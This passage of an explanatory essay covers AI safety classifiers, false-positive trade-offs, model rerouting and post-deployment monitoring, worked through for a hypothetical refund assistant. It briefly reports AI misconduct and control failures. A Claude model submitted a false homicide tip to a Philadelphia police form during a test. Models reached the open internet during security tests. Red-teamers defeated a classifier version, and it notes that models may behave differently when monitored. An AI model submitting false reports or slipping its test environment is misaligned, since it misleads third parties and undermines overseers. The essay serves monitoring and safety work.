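| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 5,000 Claude conversations | 0.38% above the usual refusals |
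| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | A month of Claude traffic | 0.05% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the guards because the tests differ so much. Benchmarks contain many borderline cases, and a filter that covers only weapons has far fewer chances to make mistakes than one that covers all harmful content. The table is more useful for showing how many mistakes a small error rate produces at high volume. A general guard that stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless queries would stop about 3,700 to 5,000 honest refund requests a month, compared with 200 frauds.

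A low false positive rate from a small test may also be unreliable. *COGNIT-Guard* reports a rate of 0.42%, which is one harmless item out of 238. That result is compatible with a true rate above 2%. The retailer would wrongly flag about 400 customers a month at the reported rate, but more than 2,000 if the true rate were above 2%.

The false-flag rate is also partly a choice. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found very different balances between false flags and misses. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 stopped harmless content far more often than they missed harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues first set the thresholds of their experimental systems so that each refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how well each withstood attack.

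Running the checks in two stages reduced the compute they needed. In an intermediate version, a small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one that needed three times as much compute. Together they used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the language model has already produced while answering. The probe adds almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of the intermediate version's. The first stage has to flag too much rather than too little, because the second never checks what the first lets through. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also has a probe on every request and a second check on what the probe flags.

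The original 2025 system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The final version needs 3.5% as much computing as its predecessor, so its overhead may be around 1%, although the two systems guard different models. Refusals fell by about a third if the final version's 0.05% is compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous generation on production traffic. They compare it instead with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger.

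Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate they would have found about four, so luck may explain part of the difference. No tester found a method that worked on all eight target questions. But determined users adapt to any filter, and experts outside the bounty programme eventually defeated the intermediate version.

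### The refund assistant's fraud screen

Suppose the retailer adds a screen that gives each request a fraud score, and staff review requests above a threshold. Of 100,000 requests a month, 200 are fraudulent and 99,800 are honest. The retailer is considering a strict threshold, Setting A, which catches 90% of frauds and flags 1% of honest requests, and a lenient one, Setting B, which catches 75% and flags 0.2%.

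| Per month | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 180 | 150 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 50 |
| Honest requests flagged | 998 | about 200 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 43% |
| Review time at five minutes a flag | 98 hours | 29 hours |

A screen that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of honest requests is still wrong in 85% of its flags when honest requests outnumber frauds by 499 to 1. This base-rate effect occurs because 1% of the honest requests is more than all the frauds. If fraud made up 14% of requests, the industry estimate for all retail returns, the same screen would flag 12,600 frauds and 860 honest requests out of every 100,000 requests, and 94% of its flags would be correct.

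To choose between the settings, let *m* be the cost of a miss and *f* the cost of a false flag. Setting A costs 20*m* + 998*f* a month and Setting B costs 50*m* + 200*f*. Setting A is cheaper when

20*m* + 998*f* < 50*m* + 200*f*

which simplifies to 798*f* < 30*m*, or *m* > 26.6*f*. The strict setting is worth having if a miss costs more than about 27 times as much as a false flag. At a fraud rate of 14%, the corresponding figure would be about a third, so the strict setting would be cheaper even if a false flag cost twice as much as a miss.

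If the average fraud costs $150 and a false flag costs only the $3 review, a miss costs 50 times as much as a false flag. Setting A is then cheaper, at about $6,500 a month against about $8,550 for Setting B, including reviews of the true frauds. If the system instead refuses every flagged claim automatically, and each wrongly refused customer costs the retailer $40 in lost business, a miss would have to cost more than $1,060 to justify Setting A. No refund can exceed $200, so even though the screen itself hasn't changed, the retailer should now choose Setting B.

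The extra flags under the strict setting are also less productive than the 15% figure suggests. Moving from Setting B to Setting A adds 828 flags, of which only 30, or fewer than 4%, are frauds. Reviewers who find almost nothing in those extra claims may become less careful. If they recognised only 80% of the frauds flagged under Setting A, they would stop 144, fewer than the 150 that fully attentive reviewers would stop under Setting B.

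A single threshold for all claims is simple but wasteful. A $3 review pays for itself when the probability of fraud times the amount at stake exceeds $3. A $150 claim is therefore worth reviewing when the probability of fraud is above 2%, and a $20 claim when it is above 15%. The retailer would first have to check that the screen's scores match real fraud rates, and it would still need the monthly cap on each customer's refunds.

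All these calculations depend on the catch rate, the hardest number to measure. The retailer can count false flags when staff review them, but it rarely hears about a miss, because nobody complains about a claim that was paid. The 90% estimate will also be based on known kinds of fraud.

### Responses other than refusal

The $40 case suggests looking for a less severe response to flagged claims before loosening the screen. The retailer could ask for a second photograph, wait until the sheets arrive at the warehouse before paying, offer an exchange or have a person review the claim. An honest customer would lose some time but could still get the money.

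Anthropic applied this idea to a whole model. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that sent flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers also rerouted suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers. Users got an answer and a notice of the switch. Anthropic said the classifiers rerouted requests in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless ones. It had deliberately made the classifiers broad so that people could use Fable 5 for other work while Anthropic refined them.

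The average of 5% is a poor guide to how often particular users are affected. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded rerouting on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and that another tester, Vals AI, found refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The classifiers would make the model nearly unusable for a biologist's work, even though a novelist might never notice them.

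By August, Anthropic had cut biology rerouting by about 85% in its tests, mainly by letting through more everyday questions about health and education. Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Even mild interventions can drive customers away if they happen often. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

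For Fable 5.1, which was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. The retailer's formula explains this choice, because a stricter setting becomes worthwhile when a miss would do more harm, even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but it defined these as uses the classifier was not intended to block. That definition excludes harmless requests inside the margin, though the people who sent them would probably call those blocks false flags.

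Rerouting can also depend on who is asking. Fable 5.2, the current version, is open to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The retailer could similarly exempt customers with years of honest returns from the fraud screen, but somebody might steal or buy such an account.

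Anthropic first chose to hide its safeguards on requests for help in building advanced AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the document published with Fable 5, which said the safeguards would make the model less effective on such requests without telling the user. Researchers objected, and within days Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would make the switch to Opus 4.8 visible and give business customers a reason for it. Hidden limits give attackers less to learn from. But users who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or a filter intervened, so they can't report a false flag, and their measurements of the model's quality will be wrong.

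Visible rerouting can distort measurements too. Bricken and colleagues warn business customers to record which model answered, because it may differ from the one they requested. Suppose the retailer ran its assistant on Fable and sold chemistry sets. A few claims might go to the weaker model, and if that model made more mistakes, the retailer would look for the cause in the wrong place without that record. Business customers also have to turn on rerouting in every part of their software that sends requests. Wherever they forget, a flagged request is refused instead.

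A provider also has to decide who pays for blocked requests. In June, Anthropic did not charge for the text of a request that it blocked before answering. It now charges for such blocks in biology, AI development and attempts to copy the model, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. Anthropic says it has the fewest false positives in those categories, but honest users flagged there by mistake are still charged.

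### Languages and settings

A filter that performs well in English may do much worse in other languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that larger open models, with 17 to 30 billion parameters, tended to block too much outside English, while the guards that let too much through all had fewer than 10 billion. Neither problem appeared in English-only tests. Guards built for agents were the most sensitive to language. The paper suggests translating requests before checking them or setting a separate threshold for each language, but it tested neither. In *Exstill*, F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts in five other languages ranged from 56% to 88% across the six guards tested.

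The language a policy is written in can also affect how a policy-reading model applies it. Pakzad found that guardrails gave different scores under English and Farsi versions of the same policy. A retailer that translates its rules for a new market therefore needs to test the translation as a new policy.

The *PGuard* filters stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of ordinary text queries but at most 0.6% of ordinary queries that included other media, such as images. A rate the retailer measures on typed complaints may therefore not hold for claims with photographs.

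Suppose Setting A flags 1% of honest requests in English but 5% in Spanish. With about 5,000 Spanish requests a month, roughly 250 honest customers would face a review. Raising the threshold for Spanish would spare many of them but let more fraud through. The retailer would struggle to measure how much more. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, it receives only about ten fraudulent Spanish claims a month, so collecting a hundred would take about ten months. Until then, it could keep the threshold and have Spanish-speaking staff review flagged requests quickly. The permission check needs no adjustment because the database lookup works the same way in every language.

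## Monitoring the system in use: what to measure and where the evidence comes from

The retailer has to estimate the fraud screen's catch rate, and most of its other figures, from evidence it collects after launch. Some of this evidence arrives within seconds and costs almost nothing to collect, but evidence that a particular decision was wrong usually takes longer and sometimes never arrives.

### What practitioners report

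NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026 by Rao and colleagues, collects the views of people who monitor AI systems or study how to do it. In April and May 2025, NIST held three online workshops: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 participants through its AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of more than 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

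| Category and question | Example for the refund assistant | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | Share of refund decisions that are wrong | Few agreed baselines; scarce ground truth; drift is hard to detect |
| Operational: is the service consistent? | Waiting times and database failures | Logs scattered across systems; hidden labour costs |
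| Human factors: is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Whether customers understand a refusal | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend; feedback is a burden on them |
| Security: can it withstand attack and misuse? | Faked photographs and hidden instructions | Models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance: does it follow laws and rules? | Whether it honours customers' legal rights | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; rules differ between places |
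| Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? | Whether refunds become harder to get for some groups | Few measures of benefit; thinly spread harms escape incident logs; effects of freely downloadable models are hard to trace |

Other problems came up whatever people were monitoring. Besides the pace of vendors' releases, participants had to deal with a lack of trusted standards and tools, and they couldn't see enough of the models they used. Money and trained staff were scarce, and companies had little incentive to report incidents. One participant said that an organisation could take months to approve even a simple field study. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. A retailer that did this would track its reply times closely but barely look at wrongful refusals.

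The NIST report records opinions and does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or whether monitoring reduces failures. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The number of statements in a category reflects what participants chose to raise. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshops than of the papers, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors, but the difference could also come from who attended the workshops.

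### Six sources of evidence

No single source will cover all six categories. The retailer has roughly six to choose from, and they fail in different ways.

| Source | What it catches | What it misses | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Amounts, actions, rule versions, sudden changes in volume | Whether a decision was right | Seconds | Engineering and storage, little per case |
| Random audits by people | Any common error a reviewer can recognise | Rare events and good fakes | Days or weeks | $3 a case in the example |
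| Complaints and appeals | Wrongful refusals, rudeness, unforeseen problems | Wrongful payments and customers who give up | Days to months | Staff time and customers' effort |
| Staff overrides | Errors in cases that staff already handle | Everything that never reaches a person | Minutes to days | Almost nothing extra |
| Incident reports | Serious or new kinds of failure, including other organisations' | Small harms spread over many people | Days to months | Investigation and legal risk |
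| Judge models | Suspect replies across all conversations | Facts missing from the text, and the judge's own blind spots | Seconds to hours | Computing, plus checks by people |

Logs are useful only if staff can link them. The chat software, the payment system and the warehouse each keep their own records, so every refund needs a case number that all of them store. Without it, the warehouse's records might show that a set of sheets came back untorn, but nobody could find the decision to refund them. Stored logs also let staff search for problems nobody had anticipated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one such search, which found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

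Monitoring misses any part of a deployment that nobody thought to include. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it changed its February assessment from "very low" to "low" and said that other similar problems had become more likely. After an outside tip in April, it confirmed a second failure on the same platforms. The retailer should therefore begin by listing every place the assistant runs, including test versions and any chat window that another team has set up.

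Unlike the other sources, random audits give each decision a known chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the overall rate, provided the auditors judge correctly. They should decide each case before they see the assistant's decision, because otherwise they may agree with it by default. An audit of 1,000 decisions would cost $3,000 and find about ten errors at the baseline rate. Like a launch test of the same size, it would include only about two frauds, and the auditors might not recognise them.

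Complaints arrive without anyone having to select cases, but they can miss whole categories of error. Suppose 600 of the month's 1,000 errors are wrongful payments and 400 are wrongful refusals. If one in four wrongly refused customers complains and no one reports a wrongful payment, the retailer hears about only 100 errors, all of them refusals. Surveys don't solve this. A participant in NIST's workshops expected most people except the unhappy to ignore pop-up surveys. Complaints are still the best chance of finding a problem that no one has defined yet. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends backing up monitoring software with teams who can respond to the people affected, and watching for new groups of users whom a system may treat differently, such as customers who start writing in a language the retailer never tested.

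Overrides take little effort to collect because staff produce them as they work. They are more useful if staff record a reason, since "customer sent a second photograph" and "assistant misread the date" need different fixes. A low override rate can mean that the assistant is doing well, or that tired reviewers are approving everything.

Incident reports from elsewhere can warn the retailer about a new kind of fraud before it arrives, but they can't show how often things go wrong. Rao and colleagues found that each public incident database uses its own criteria, and participants in their study thought that entries depended heavily on news coverage. The OECD entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) concerns a laboratory study of simulated situations. No real-world harm occurred, as the entry's AI-generated summary states. Such an entry may be worth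 reading, but it shouldn't count as a failure in use.

### When the right answer comes late or never

Most of these measures depend on ground truth, meaning the correct answer for a case. A paper cited by Rao and colleagues describes it as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment, and the refund assistant would face all three problems.

If the retailer pays for torn sheets today and the warehouse inspects them three weeks later, any error is confirmed late. This delay makes the latest month look better than it was. If inspections confirm only half of a month's errors by the time the month ends, a report written on 31 July might show 1,000 errors for June and 500 for July, even though nothing had improved. The retailer can avoid this by comparing error counts taken the same length of time after each month ends, for instance 30 days.

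Ground truth is hard to establish when it takes a video call or an expert who can examine a photograph. For some refused claims it can never be established, because the customer throws the item away. There may also be no agreed answer, as when two experienced reviewers disagree about a loyal customer who returns a lamp two days after the deadline. Having two people label a share of the audited cases separately is useful because frequent disagreement suggests that the written rule is vague.

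A fixed set of settled cases helps a little, because staff can rerun it every week and quickly learn whether the assistant's answers have changed. But the set contains only the kinds of claim staff knew about when they assembled it.

### A panel of judge models

Because human labels are so scarce, operators may want an AI model to score every conversation. *Who judges the judges?* tested such judge models on 49 pairs of prompts and responses covering transparency, privacy, manipulation, human oversight and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Each pair came with four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response on a sensitive subject encourages the user to consult a professional. The author answered all the questions, as did four small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, run on a single laptop.

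The best judge, Microsoft's phi4-mini, agreed with the author 69.1% of the time on average, and the largest, from Mistral, 51.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%. The order of the questions mattered a great deal for some judges. On privacy, phi4-mini's agreement fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when the same four questions were reordered.

The paper then built a panel by giving each subject to the judge that had done best on it. This specialised panel scored 72.6%, while averaging all four judges gave 61.8%. The paper concludes that specialisation works, but it chose the judges and scored the panel on the same cases. Picking the highest score in every subject can never give a lower total than the best single judge, so the test could hardly have counted against specialisation. The panel uses only two of the four models. It keeps phi4-mini for three subjects, and nearly all of its 3.5-point gain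 over the best single judge comes from the ten cases on transparency, where Alibaba's qwen3 scored 66.7% and phi4-mini 50.0%. The paper estimates that any such score is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and perhaps by 30, because the four answers about one case are related.

A more promising idea is to use disagreement between judges to decide which cases people should review. In the most extreme example, one judge scored a response 0 and another scored it 1. But the paper hasn't yet shown that such cases contain more violations, and judges with a shared weakness will agree on the wrong answer. In early versions of the test, for example, small models tended to answer "true", meaning compliant, whatever the response contained.

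Judges' explanations are a poor guide to their accuracy. The Mistral model's reasons supported its scores in 92.7% of entries on a separate benchmark, yet its verdicts on the 49 cases were little better than chance. Larger current models would probably do much better than these four, but a retailer would still need to test them on its own claims, because a judge that can apply a privacy rule may still be poor at assessing claims about torn sheets.

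### Checking a judge against people

To check a judge, the retailer needs cases that people have labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should label each case, and the retailer should first measure how well they agree, since a judge can't match a standard that people don't share. *Who judges the judges?* acknowledges that it lacks this step. The retailer should also test the finished judge on cases it did not use to choose the model or write the instructions.

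How often a judge agrees with people can be a very misleading measure when errors are rare. Suppose a judge flags 80% of the assistant's wrong decisions and 3% of its right ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, the judge flags 800 wrong decisions and 2,970 right ones, and agrees with people 96.8% of the time. A judge that approved everything would catch no errors but agree with people 99% of the time.

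Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if the judge and the people gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the judge that approves everything, and about 0.3 for the judge that flags errors. The retailer should also report the catch rate and the false-flag rate separately, because a single figure can hide the fact that a judge misses most errors.

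The judge's flags are not a count of errors either. It flags 3.77% of decisions when only 1% are wrong. If the retailer knows the catch rate *c* and the false-flag rate *f*, it can work back from the share flagged, *q*, to the true error rate:

error rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*) = (0.0377 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.01

This works only if the estimate of *f* is accurate. If the retailer had estimated *f* at 2.5% instead of 3%, the formula would give an error rate of 1.6%, and at 3.5% it would give about 0.35%. It is therefore better to use judges to find cases worth reading and random audits to measure how often the assistant is wrong.

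Any change to the judge calls for a new check. In the paper, adding five worked examples per subject to the judges' instructions improved three of the four judges by 5 to 12 points overall. The fourth, qwen3, stayed level overall because its gains and losses offset each other, including a gain of 44 points on prompt injection and a loss of 30 on human oversight. A retailer that looked only at the total would have missed both changes. The retailer may also want a judge from a different developer than the assistant's. The paper cites earlier research in which models favoured job applications written by their own family of models, although its own judges showed no such preference.

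### A monitoring plan for the refund assistant

These strengths and weaknesses suggest the following rough plan, which assumes that a thorough investigation costs $15 and the judge costs half a cent per conversation.

| Question | Evidence | Timing | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a payment break a cap or go out twice? | Payment logs, with an alert for every breach | Continuous | Small |
| How many decisions are wrong? | Random audit of 1,000 decisions | Weekly batches | $3,000 |
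| Do Spanish-speaking customers fare worse? | 300 extra Spanish requests, chosen at random | Weekly batches | $900 |
| How much fraud gets paid? | Thorough investigation of 100 random paid claims supported only by a photograph | Monthly, once the goods arrive | $1,500 |
| What has nobody foreseen? | Complaints, appeals, overrides and outside incident reports | Daily | Existing staff |
| Which conversations deserve a closer look? | Judge model on all of them, with staff reading the 200 most suspect | Daily | $1,100 |

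The total is about $6,500 a month. If an average error costs $50, the plan pays for itself once it helps the retailer prevent 130 errors a month.

The retailer audits extra Spanish requests because the main audit would include only about 50. At the 6% error rate in the earlier example, staff would find about three errors in those 50, too few to support firm conclusions. With 300 more requests, they would find about 21. The retailer has to leave the extra requests out when it calculates the overall error rate, or Spanish would count too heavily. The sample sizes it needs, and the changes in results that should raise an alarm, depend on how much the results vary by chance.

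Participants in NIST's workshops asked how often to monitor and whether "continuous" meant literally continuous. In the plan, the frequency depends on what is being measured. A duplicate payment needs an alert within seconds, while an error rate based on a few dozen cases a day would mostly show noise if checked that often. Some events, such as a new version of the language model or a new product line, should also prompt an extra audit.

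### Privacy and the loss of detail

All of this monitoring involves reading customers' conversations. Removing names and addresses protects privacy less than one might expect, because a customer explaining why they are returning a cot may disclose something far more private. Rao and colleagues cite work on chatbot conversations in which detectors for personal information mostly missed the sensitive content of sexual stories. They also cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's actions could identify its user even if an identifier revealed nothing.

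One response is to show staff only summaries of many conversations. One example is Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models. For the refund assistant, software could summarise each chat, group similar summaries and show staff a line such as "damaged bedding, 1,400 claims, up 20%". It might hide any group smaller than 50 so that nobody could recognise an individual.

The same minimum would hide a new fraud that 20 people had tried. Staff who did notice a suspicious group could not tell which payments to investigate or which customers to repay. Clio's developers call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", according to Rao and colleagues. The developers also acknowledge that the tool can't establish what users intended, that its findings may not apply to other AI systems, and that chat data doesn't directly show the wider effects on society.

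The retailer could use summaries for routine monitoring and let a few named staff open individual conversations for a stated reason, such as a complaint or a breached cap. It should log each time they do so. The random audit needs full conversations, but only for about 1% of customers.

### What developers and deployers can each see

The retailer that deploys the assistant and the developer of its language model hold different parts of the evidence. The retailer has the orders, warehouse inspections and complaints, but it can't see how the developer trained the model and may not know what changed in the latest version. This missing information can matter a good deal. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

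The developer may see requests from thousands of businesses, so it can notice patterns that no single customer could. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks. If a gang sent the same fake photograph to ten retailers, each might see one ordinary claim, but a developer that served all ten could in principle spot the repetition. The developer wouldn't know, however, whether the goods in a particular claim were really damaged. It might also see refusals rise after a model update without knowing whether those refusals were wrong.

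Sharing information would help both the retailer and the developer, but logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and developers often promise business customers that they will keep data private. Companies also worry about lawsuits and trade secrets. When a deployer downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, the developer may see nothing of how it is used. The retailer could at least ask for a contract term requiring notice of model changes, and regularly send the developer a sample of confirmed errors with customers' details removed. Any legal duties to monitor and report apply in addition to these arrangements.

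### The Philadelphia tip

Even an organisation that controls both the model and its use can take a long time to notice a harmful action. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its Claude Haiku 4.5 model made up example tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

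The police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered it more than two months after the event, which leaves less than three weeks between discovery and notice.

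The usual sources of evidence were slow to reveal the tip. Nobody complained, because the spam mark kept it from the people it could have misled. A random audit would have found it only by picking that run. Anthropic presumably had a record of the action from the first day, but the record was of little use until somebody searched it for the right thing. An alert whenever a model submitted a form to an outside website could have brought the tip to someone's attention that day, and a permission check could have stopped it.

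Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour and reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, the impact was small partly because the tip was marked as spam. If it had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them it was false. The delay in discovering a problem also affects how long an organisation needs to keep its logs. If the retailer deleted conversations after 30 days, the relevant ones would be gone by the time a problem came to light after 81 days.

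## Telling a real change from chance

Suppose a weekly audit finds five errors in 250 of the refund assistant's decisions. That rate of 2% is twice the baseline, but the increase may be due to chance. Even if the true rate is still 1%, an audit of this size will find five or more errors in about one week in nine. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. To set one, the retailer has to know how much its results vary by chance and what kind of change it wants to detect.

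### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the correct answers to those inputs, or in the system's own behaviour.

A change in the inputs may do no harm. If a bedding sale doubles the share of claims about sheets, and the assistant handles those claims as well as any others, the error rate stays at 1%. But suppose Spanish requests, 6% of which the assistant gets wrong in the earlier example, double from 5,000 to 10,000 a month while the total stays at 100,000. Total errors then rise from 1,000 to about 1,260, even though the assistant has not become worse at any kind of request.

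Similar changes in a model's inputs can have opposite effects on its error rate. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) applied an income-prediction model trained on Californian data to Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The average inputs in both places differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

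Harm can also occur without any change in the inputs. Suppose the retailer extends its returns deadline from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates the assistant. Customers send the same requests as before, but the assistant still refuses to accept a lamp returned after 45 days, which the new policy allows. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a similar failure in a simulated mental-health classifier, whose performance fell while tests on the three most predictive inputs found no significant change.

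In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone, from concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same input. They add label shift, a change in the mix of right answers. The retailer would have label shift if fraud rose from 0.2% to 0.4% of claims while fraudsters kept using the same tricks.

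In the third kind of drift, the system itself changes, for instance when the developer releases a new model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other sources of drift, including document retrieval, tools and the refusal policy. The retailer can check for system changes by rerunning its fixed set of settled cases. It can compare inputs without knowing the right answers, but it needs fresh audits to find out whether the right answers have changed.

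### How many decisions to audit

The retailer wants to know whether the error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the rate is 2%.

In an audit of *N* decisions, the observed rate varies around the true rate *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). To keep false alarms to 5%, the alarm line has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 1%. To catch 80% of real doublings, it has to be 0.842 standard deviations below 2%. Both conditions describe the same line, so

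0.01 + 1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99/*N*) = 0.02 − 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98/*N*)

and therefore

*N* = ((1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.14) / 0.01)² ≈ 790

The alarm line falls at 13 errors, and about eight are expected at the baseline. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the same formula, with an optional correction that adds 100 decisions to the sample here. The approximation also works only when enough errors are expected, so NIST suggests at least 500 cases when the baseline is 1%. The retailer's 1,000 audits a month meet all these requirements.

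Thirteen errors in 790 is a rate of 1.6%. That is good evidence that the rate has risen above 1%, but it doesn't show that the assistant has broken its 2% limit. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately against past performance and against the required minimum.

Detecting smaller changes requires much larger audits. Auditors need to check about 2,800 decisions to tell a rate of 1.5% from 1%, and about 4,000 to notice that fraud has doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, even if they recognise every fraud.

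Testing each customer group separately requires more audits. Five groups need 790 each, or 3,950 in all. Running five tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, also gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. If the retailer tightens each test to 1% to compensate, each group needs about 1,220 audits. The total is then 6,100 audits a month, nearly eight times the number for a single overall test, and they cost $18,300.

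Pooling groups takes fewer resources but can completely hide a change that affects only one of them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild fall in the quality of AI answers on one measure for one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, even when a strong AI judge scored 30% of the answers, but a monitor that tested each topic separately detected it with the same amount of scoring.

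The retailer can accept detecting only large changes in small groups. Its monitoring plan covers about 350 Spanish decisions a month. If eight errors in a month trigger an alarm, the retailer will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. It will catch a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% about four times in five, but it will miss a rise to 2% more often than not.

### When an audit finds no failures

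An audit can find no failures even if the system sometimes fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After *n* cases without a failure, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below this limit. Process Excellence Network notes that the rule is slightly cautious. To show that a rate is below 1%, the rule requires 300 clean cases, but 299 are enough.

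If staff audit 1,000 conversations and find none in which the assistant revealed another customer's payment details, the leak rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 leaks a month. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to read 300,000 conversations, which is three months of the assistant's entire traffic. So the retailer can't verify a limit of zero by sampling.

### Looking again every week

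A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If the retailer runs an independent test every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. With monthly tests, the chance is 46%.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each week. But this raises the alarm line, so each weekly audit needs about 1,800 decisions to keep an 80% chance of catching a doubling. That would cost over $20,000 a month. Each test would also use only that week's data, so evidence from three slightly bad weeks in a row would not accumulate.

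### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have handled repeated checks with control charts, which Shewhart invented, since the 1920s. A chart plots each day's result around a centre line, usually with limits three standard deviations above and below it. If the retailer audits 100 decisions a day at the 1% baseline, it expects one error, with a standard deviation of about one, so four errors cross the upper limit. Even if the error rate hasn't changed, four or more errors turn up about every 54 days. Data that follow a bell curve would cross that limit by chance only about once in two years, but small counts are skewed towards high values.

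A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, also uses the earlier days:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the number of errors on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the retailer subtracts every day. The sum never falls below zero, so a long good spell can't cancel out a later bad one. The retailer raises an alarm when the sum goes above *h*.

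With 100 audits a day, a sensible *k* is 1.5, halfway between the one error a day expected at 1% and the two expected at 2%. Suppose *h* is 5 and the daily errors are 1, 3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 2. The sum is then 0, 1.5, 2, 0.5, 3, 3.5, 5 and 5.5. The alarm comes on the eighth day, when the sum first exceeds *h*, even though no single day had more than four errors.

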